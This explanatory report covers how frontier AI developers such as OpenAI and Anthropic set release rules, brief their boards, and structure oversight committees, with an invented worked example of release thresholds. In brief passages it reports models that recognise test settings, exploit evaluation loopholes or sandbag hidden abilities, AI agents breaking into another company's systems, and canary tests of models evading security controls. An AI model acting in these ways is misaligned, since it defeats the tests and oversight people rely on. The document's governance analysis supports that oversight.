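# How AI developers decide to release frontier models, and what their boards are told

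## What are deployment decision rules and board briefings?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Before customers get a new one, someone at the company must decide that it is safe enough. A deployment decision rule is a stated condition that must be met before the company may release the model or let its own staff use it. A board briefing is the document or presentation used to inform the company's directors of the decision, the evidence for it and its risks.

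OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains an early example of a deployment decision rule. The company committed to scoring each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, scoring it again with protective measures in place, and releasing the model only if the second score was medium or lower. A director who wants to check a decision under that rule needs to know the score, how the testers arrived at it, and what they left untested. The rule is available online, but hardly anyone outside the company can read what the directors were given.

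Rules like this one belong to a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic set a similar threshold in 2023. These rules don't cover biased answers or invented facts, which the companies handle under other policies.

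### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies, and says that it was itself the first major AI company to publish one. To explain why such policies were needed, Anthropic compared AI models to imaginary cars, where each new car model had some chance of having a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Unlike car makers, who know roughly what next year's car will do, AI developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it during and after training, so they have to decide again whether to release each new one.

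Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, with the approval of its board. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic adapted from the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as some knowledge of bioweapons, but these abilities are too unreliable to be useful. A level 3 model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or can act on its own to a limited degree. Higher levels require stricter safety measures. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with these measures.

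Anthropic compared this process to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on the market. The comparison is limited because Anthropic wrote its own test and judged the results itself, while an aircraft maker has to satisfy an outside regulator before its planes can carry passengers.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the beta framework. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI called its dividing lines between the risk levels "speculative" because the science was so young.

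Governments then took up the idea. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France. Under the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full from AGORA, the companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to go ahead with a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also committed to internal accountability, with roles and resources to match, but made no commitment about what directors would get to read.

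The companies have kept rewriting their policies since. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026. That month OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was reworking the Preparedness Framework too. Anyone judging a past release therefore has to find out which version was in force at the time.

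### One release, step by step

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is explicit enough to trace how it would apply to a particular model, such as a new one that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to significant changes in how people can use an older model, such as publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The new model therefore has to go through the tests, most of which are automated. For each automated test, OpenAI picks in advance a score that would be a warning sign. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, along with the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would also try to get past the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find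 a way to get more out of it. If doubt remains, outside experts can probe the model by hand or run laboratory studies, which take far more time and money.

The results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reads it and decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For hacking, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the higher Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The decision relies on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so two honest reviewers could read the same report and disagree about whether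 the model has reached a threshold.

A finding can also change within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

Once the model in the example has reached High, the company has to choose its safeguards. These are measures that reduce the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access and guarding the weights against theft. At OpenAI, staff first list the ways this deployment of the model could lead to severe harm, whether through a malicious user or through the model itself acting against what its developers and users want. They then pick safeguards against each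 and decide how to measure whether those work and how well they have to work. All this goes into a Safeguards Report, which must include an estimate of the residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place) and any notable gaps in the information.

SAG can now recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose an alternative, such as release only to vetted customers. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, considers the recommendation, decides whether to release the model, and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

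If the answer is yes, the developer releases the model and, for a major release, normally publishes a system card, its public report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes these cards as covering safety tests, performance limits, social risks such as bias, and the results of deliberate attacks on the model. Two months later, in the second version of its framework, OpenAI promised to publish its reasons for deploying as well. After release, automated monitors look for misuse and staff can block offending accounts. If there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, the company must review whether its protections are still sufficient.

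Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the public has access. A model with access to the company's code and tools can do harm there before any customer has seen it. The 2025 framework already covered some of this. For a model at the High level in hacking, OpenAI called for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The company became stricter after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, likewise has a section on the review that comes before internal use. Directors therefore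 have several decisions to oversee for each model, and they miss the earlier ones if they hear only about the public launch.

### What a board does, and what it has to go on

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Most directors of a large company have other work and meet as a board only several times a year. The executives manage the company from day to day, which includes hiring the testers, setting the launch date and signing off the model. The directors oversee the executives by asking whether they followed the company's own deployment rule and relied on good evidence, and by stepping in if they did not.

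Directors have no test laboratory of their own, so nearly everything they know about a model comes from the people whose decision they are supposed to check, and those people also feel pressure to launch. A briefing can mislead directors even if every sentence in it is true. For example, "The model did not reach the High threshold" may rest on months of work by outside experts or on a few days of automated tests, and directors cannot tell which unless someone tells them. The timing of a briefing also matters, because the power to reverse a release is much less useful after launch. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

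It also matters whether directors receive information automatically or have to ask for it. Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI's directors were to get a monthly risk report and receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". The company dropped that wording from the 2025 version, which gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. That right is real, but directors have to know there is something to ask about before they can use it.

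The beta also gives two examples of how OpenAI should handle a finding. In one, the testers report that a newly trained model has reached high risk in persuasion. The head of SAG accepts their evidence and sends the executives a plan for extra protections, and all the documents go to the board at the same time. The executives agree, and the board "does not overrule the decision". The board responds the same way in the other example. When oversight works, directors probably read the documents, find them in order and leave the decision alone most of the time, but an outsider couldn't distinguish this from a board that never read them.

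### What the public can read

AI developers publish their frameworks and system cards, but they, like companies in other industries, almost never publish board papers, which tend to contain trade secrets, security details and legal advice. Several other documents fall between the two in how public they are.

| Document | Main readers | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Staff and the public | Yes |
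| OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | SAG | Only what the company chooses to publish from them |
| SAG's recommendation | The chief executive | Only as far as OpenAI reports it |
| Board briefing | Directors | Almost never |
| System card | Users, researchers, journalists | Yes, though the developer may leave things out |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Leadership, overseers and the public | Yes, with redactions |

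Employees can learn somewhat more than the public. At OpenAI, they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though access to highly sensitive information is limited.

Developers deliberately leave some information out of the public versions. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, for instance to protect safety or its intellectual property. The Seoul signatories, in AGORA's copy of the text, made a similar exception for details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. These exceptions are sensible, since publishing a way round a safeguard would weaken it. But the company decides where they apply, and it can be hard to distinguish a sensitive weakness in a test from a merely embarrassing one.

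The policy history on Anthropic's website contains an example of such a weakness. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. An internal Capability Report had recorded the problem. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it may well have been right. Still, tests with this fault make a model look less capable than it is, and a director who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them. In February 2026 the company published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that there is a different internal version.

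Few internal papers are public, so it matters whether a source shows what powers a board has or how it has used them. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that the Safety and Security Committee of its board has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This is good evidence that the company gave the committee that power. Other evidence, such as court records, testimony or leaks, would be needed to show whether the committee has ever used it, and what information its members had when they let a release go ahead. Overseers rarely speak in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is an exception, as it closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. However, the commentary appears in a report that the company publishes about itself.

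## How does a safety principle become a rule for releasing a model?

Nearly everyone at an AI company would accept the principle "do not release a model that could cause severe harm", but nobody can apply it as written. Almost any capable model could contribute to severe harm, and the principle doesn't specify how likely that has to be before the company should hold the model back. To turn the principle into a release rule, a company has to decide which harms count, what evidence it will consider, and how much risk is too much.

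OpenAI used five criteria to decide which harms the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework would cover. OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible route from the model to the harm and to measure the ability involved. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research met all five criteria. Persuasion, which the 2023 version had covered, did not meet all five, so it no longer counted in release decisions under that framework. It returned in 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in a separate framework that OpenAI wrote for new legal requirements.

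Developers have used four kinds of rule to decide what evidence they need and how much risk is too much: a capability threshold, a limit on residual risk, a comparison with other models, and a safety case.

### Four forms of the rule

A capability threshold ties the release decision to what the model can do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High threshold "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help towards making a known weapon. A novice is anyone with basic technical training, and the model must let that person do more than they could with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

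Rules of this form are attractive because testers can measure an ability far more easily than a risk. For that reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI advised developers in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The wording is still imprecise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives) lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. "Sufficiently minimize" is no more precise. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard for High models "super vague" and complained that nobody could tell what level of assurance would suffice. The complaint seems fair, since the more detailed misuse standard quoted in the post repeats the words "sufficiently minimize".

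OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures only define which risks count, and the passage on accepting risk sets no maximum probability for such an incident. OpenAI considers both scale and probability, allows for "appropriate safety margins", and again relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It also records why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

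Developers compare a model with others to judge its marginal risk, the danger that releasing it adds to what is already out there. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI then has to judge what counts as comparable, largely from outside the other company.

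A safety case requires whoever wants to go ahead with a model to argue that its risks are acceptable, whereas a capability threshold can let a model through just because nobody found a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, required such an argument, called an "affirmative case", for any model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would have to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

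In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, so they were not yet a rule for releasing models. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. Even when a safety case is complete, someone must judge whether its argument holds, and the people who write it usually want it to be accepted.

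### The simplest formal rule

Behind all four forms is a trade between the harm from releasing a dangerous model and the cost of holding back a safe one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous as released, L the harm it would do in that case, and C the cost of a delay that would remove the danger. If the company releases now, the expected harm (the average over many such decisions) is p times L. If it waits, it pays C for certain. Releasing is the better choice only if

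pL < C, or, after dividing both sides by L, p < C/L.

C covers the company's lost sales and whatever users would have gained from the model during the delay. Estimating L requires putting deaths and money on one scale. In practice, a delay may only reduce the probability of harm from p to a smaller probability q. The company should then compare C with (p − q)L, the expected harm that waiting would prevent.

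Each form of the rule deals with part of this inequality. A limit on residual risk caps pL with the safeguards in place. A capability threshold is a substitute that takes less work to apply, and it marks the point at which pL would probably be too high without extra safeguards. When a developer compares a model with its rivals, L includes only the harm the model adds. In a safety case, the developer argues that pL is small enough to accept.

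In an invented example, releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage (L), and delaying the release would cost $200 million (C). C/L is 0.2%, so the company should release the model only if it puts the chance that the model is dangerous below 0.2%. Before testing, the company thinks that 5% of models like this one are dangerous. Its test misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

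Of 10,000 such models, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe. The test would clear 50 of the dangerous models and 8,550 of the safe ones. Of the 8,600 models with a clean result, 50 would be dangerous, so p is about 0.58%. That is nearly three times the limit, so the company should hold the model. If it then runs a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' mistakes are independent, that test would clear 5 of the 50 remaining dangerous models and 7,695 of the remaining safe ones. Now p is 5 in 7,700, or about 0.065%, and the company can release the model.

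| Evidence in the invented example | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm from release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | $5 billion | Hold |
| One test, which flags the model | 32% | $32 billion | Hold |
| One clean test | 0.58% | $580 million | Hold |
| Two clean tests with independent mistakes | 0.065% | $65 million | Release |
| Two clean tests; the second catches half of the dangerous models that the first missed | 0.32% | $320 million | Hold |
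| Two clean tests; the second catches none of them | 0.65% | $650 million | Hold |

A single test is useless here because the company would hold the model whatever the result, just as it would without a test. If the company instead runs two independent tests and releases the model only when both are clean, damage and delays cost it and the rest of the world an average of $96 million per model, compared with $200 million if it always waits.

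All this depends on the tests failing in different ways. If they share a flaw that lets the same dangerous models past both, all 50 remain after the second test and p is about 0.65%. The company believes p is a tenth of that, so it releases. On average it then causes about $545 million of damage and delay per model, and would have done better to skip the tests and wait. Release is the right choice after two clean results only if the second test catches at least 35 of the 50 dangerous models that the first one missed.

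Tests do sometimes share flaws of this kind. In October 2024, Anthropic reported faulty tests that would all have understated the model's abilities because of the same gap. A model that can tell when it is being tested is a harder problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If such a model hides an ability, more tests of the same sort won't reveal it. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and its 2025 framework proposes either finding tests that overcome it or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

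### Why "cannot rule out" is enough to act

After one clean test, the model in the example is more than 99% likely to be safe, but the company should still delay its release. Even a model that fails the test has about a two-in-three chance of being safe. A company that delayed release only when danger was proven would release the model in both cases, and on average this would do far more damage than delaying. When L is 500 times C, the company needs good reason to think danger is improbable, and a lack of evidence of danger isn't enough.

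Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules for treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when they cannot rule it out. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it was "unable to make the required showing", it would act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI says in its 2026 framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It did this with Astra, based on what OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls "preliminary evidence".

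"Rule out" has to mean that the probability is below some small limit, such as the 0.2% in the example, because no company would ever release a model if the probability had to be zero. A company that doesn't state a limit leaves it to the people deciding on the release. Requiring two clean tests also has a drawback, because it delays 1,805 of the 9,500 safe models. If the possible damage were $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the limit would rise to 2% and one clean test would be enough.

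The limit also depends on whose losses L includes. A company that cared only about its own money, and expected the courts or bankruptcy to cap its share of the damage at $1 billion, would calculate a limit of 20% and release the model without testing it. This is a large part of the case for having someone outside the company set the limit.

### Should the limit be a number?

Other dangerous industries do state a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, in many industries, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly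 disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Koessler and her co-authors argue for such limits because they address the harm itself. A company that looks only at a model's abilities may spend heavily on guarding against one that attackers can't use, or one that society is already well defended against. A limit in deaths or dollars also lets the company compare hacking with bioweapons and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Fixing the limit beforehand keeps executives from seeing a risk estimate just before launch and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. Regulators could set the limit and let developers find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

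However, nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Developers have little data from past incidents, the worst events are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. In the invented example, if the company had started from 1% instead of 5%, a single clean test would have brought p down to 0.11%, and it would have released the model. So the decision can depend on a starting figure on which two sensible experts might differ by a factor of five. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, because wishful thinking looks rigorous when it is expressed as a number.

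People also disagree about the right level. The same paper cites a survey in which limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies set a risk limit, trace how a model could cause harm, work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold there. The risk estimate would inform the decision but not determine it. They suggest, for instance, that an estimate above the limit might require the company to run more thorough tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

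*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) goes further, proposing that developers for now describe the severity of a harm in scenarios with numerical probabilities attached, and eventually express both severity and probability in numbers. It found no developer that explicitly did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a zero on this point because it lists abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" without giving their probability.

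*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities, meaning informed people's stated degrees of belief, where experts can't agree on a likelihood. It also describes how the American drug regulator splits the risk of a medical device into the chance of a malfunction, the chance that the malfunction hurts the patient, and the number of patients exposed. Splitting a risk this way makes an optimistic guess harder to hide, although estimates of the parts for a novel AI attack would still be mostly judgement.

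Others doubt that companies should choose the number at all. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, so developers can use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that no one can verify, and end up with "a veneer of safety". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field at each stage of ordinary risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before analysing the risk. It concluded that the practices emerging at frontier developers often depart from these established methods.

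The objection that estimates may be bad is a good reason not to base a release decision on a number alone, but a weaker reason to have no number. A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster whether or not anyone writes it down. A written estimate, with a range and the reasons for it, at least gives an overseer something to question.

### Should a rival's release change the rule?

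The argument for taking rivals into account follows from the formula. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, holding a model back protects hardly anyone and deprives users of its benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a model whose weights anyone can download adds very little risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and available elsewhere. In the invented example, suppose a rival's unprotected model already exposes the world to nine tenths of the damage. The company's release would add only the remaining $10 billion, its limit would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and it could go ahead after one clean test.

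OpenAI attached three conditions to its clause:

- The company must assess that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the change meant OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to such a release, but it only permits OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, and OpenAI would still have to meet the three conditions.

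Critics fear a race to lower standards. Once a careless company releases a dangerous model, a careful one may relax its standard, and the next company then judges itself partly against that relaxed standard. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would stop it from going below the least careful company's standard, but not from dropping most of the way to it. Several companies could also each add less than a "meaningful" amount of risk, but add a meaningful amount together.

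The result depends heavily on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues think that added risk is usually the right measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies count it in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But they note that no one has settled whether the baseline should include today's AI models, or the company's own earlier ones. If it does, a company can raise the risk in small steps and find each step negligible. They are most worried about including models that competitors are expected to release, since every company could then justify being reckless by saying it expects the others to be. OpenAI's clause avoids that problem because the company has to confirm that the other developer has actually acted.

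Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI lists the evidence that its internal reviewers should use to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, including "the baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions, including the public acknowledgement, apply only to the marginal-risk clause, so a rival's release could make reviewers more lenient in an ordinary judgement without anyone outside OpenAI hearing of it. The added risk is also hard to check because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and rival models.

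Drug companies compete hard but rarely do so by cutting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who refuse unsafe drugs, heavy liability, and patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines, whereas AI customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. If every AI developer had to meet the same minimum safety standard, a careful company would have much less need for a clause about competitors that take less care.

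OpenAI's leaders have moved towards that position. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, published by the Greek outlet InfoCom on 1 December 2026, describes a proposal in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, called for common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI said that it had paused training of its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced. They would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such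 scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

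## Who decides at OpenAI, and what can its board stop?

At OpenAI the chief executive, Sam Altman, decides whether to release a model, unless he names someone else to decide. A group of staff advises him, and a committee of directors can review his decision. OpenAI set out these roles in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The roles matter because the framework relies heavily on judgement. If safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the person who judges what is sufficient largely determines whether the model is released.

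Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force, although OpenAI has been rewriting it since at least August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* linked the rewrite to models approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and noted that much of the document dated from 2023. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new safety documents on training, and no successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by mid-November.

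In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the update was apparently unfinished when Astra met that threshold. Version 2's examples of safeguards and security controls are all for the High level, so it gives little guidance on a Critical model beyond the order to halt development.

### From test results to a decision

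Before writing a report, OpenAI has to decide whether its framework applies. The framework covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. That includes AI agents that only OpenAI staff will use, if they are a big enough advance. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. A model judged to fall outside the framework gets no report of its own, so directors who read only the reports won't learn about it.

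For a model covered by the framework, SAG starts with the automated test results in the Capabilities Report. It can ask for a "deep dive" by human experts, but if the scores stay below OpenAI's warning levels, it may recommend no further action, so a model can pass SAG's review on automated tests alone. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available, and SAG can choose whether to ask for an independent expert's opinion.

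If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs the Safeguards Report, which must cover the routes to severe harm and the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information.

If the danger is that criminals will use the model to break into computer systems, OpenAI can argue that users won't be able to get harmful help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trusted people will have access. Its evidence might include how quickly it fixes a new jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), or how often testers open accounts undetected.

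If the danger is instead that the model will act harmfully on its own, OpenAI can argue that the model isn't able to do so, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that human and automated overseers would stop it, or that it has no access to the systems it would need. One suggested test is a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to get past weaker versions of the security controls. If it succeeds, OpenAI has some warning before the model can defeat the real ones.

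Under the 2023 beta, staff instead scored the model a second time with its safeguards on. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed" and assesses each safeguard separately. The change makes sense, because a model that refuses every dangerous request will get a low score until somebody finds a jailbreak. But the beta produced a score that a director could compare with a fixed limit. Under version 2, SAG finds that it is "confident" in the safeguards, and the director has to work out what that confidence is based on.

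OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the structure of version 2 more sensible than the beta's and welcomed the attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it found the safeguards against such misbehaviour inadequate and concluded that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment".

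After receiving both reports, SAG advises the chief executive to release the model, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. It also expects most releases to need few new safeguards, since staff can reuse those from earlier releases. A director should therefore ask which model the safeguards were first tested on, and whether the new model is more capable.

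### How independent is the Safety Advisory Group?

SAG has very little formal independence. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for renewable one-year terms and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. The same person appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Version 2 allows the leadership to make decisions without SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

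There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. The people who understand a new model best usually work for the company, and yearly terms let OpenAI bring in new members while keeping some experienced ones. OpenAI also promises to document the reports SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning, so there should be a record for directors to find if the chief executive overrules SAG.

The need to act quickly, for example to withdraw a model that is causing harm, is a weaker reason to let executives decide without SAG, because version 2 has a separate fast-track procedure for urgent risks. The power to decide without SAG also isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. If executives used it to approve a launch, directors might have no SAG recommendation to compare with the decision, and version 2 doesn't require anyone to tell them that this has happened.

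When SAG and Altman agree, directors shouldn't treat that as two independent judgements, though none of this shows that SAG's members are timid or that Altman ignores them. Like the second test in the previous section's invented example, the second judgement adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes. Directors could get a more independent opinion by appointing SAG's chair themselves, or by asking to hear from any member who disagreed.

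### How the board's committee took shape

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the directors leading it were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical leaders also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and safety systems. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes.

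The committee was not yet a real check on Altman, the chief executive, because he and staff who worked for him sat on it. Paul Nakasone, a retired American general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when he became an OpenAI director. OpenAI's announcement of his appointment still listed Altman as a committee member.

As a result of the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five technical leaders were no longer listed as members.

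Executives would brief the new committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. It and the full board would oversee launches, and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work. The committee reviewed the safety evaluation results for o1, the company's first reasoning model, and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch. OpenAI did not say whether the committee finished this review before customers got the first version of o1, or whether it asked for any changes, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee helped make the launch decision or only read about it.

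Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, the business that develops and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the Group.

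Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the Group's, according to a fact check on Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* page. He can therefore hear about the company's commercial affairs but not vote on them. The two boards are still closely linked, since Taylor chairs both.

### Does the committee have the final say?

Version 2 of the framework leaves "all final decisions" to the chief executive or his delegate, but these decisions are final only among the managers, who answer to the directors. Under version 2, the SSC can review a decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course. This oversight partly reconciles the framework with press reports, which often describe the SSC as having the final say on releases.

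These documents are less clear about what the committee can do alone. Version 2 gives the board as a whole the power to reverse decisions. Under the September 2024 announcement, the committee oversees launches "along with the full board". In either case, the committee might be unable to stop a launch that most of the other directors wanted. Version 2 also predates the restructuring, so it doesn't specify whether "the Board" now means the Foundation's board or the Group's.

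In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published the terms on which she would not object to the restructuring. The SSC would remain with the nonprofit and could require further safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On those terms, "final say" is a fair description of the committee's power when it chooses to act.

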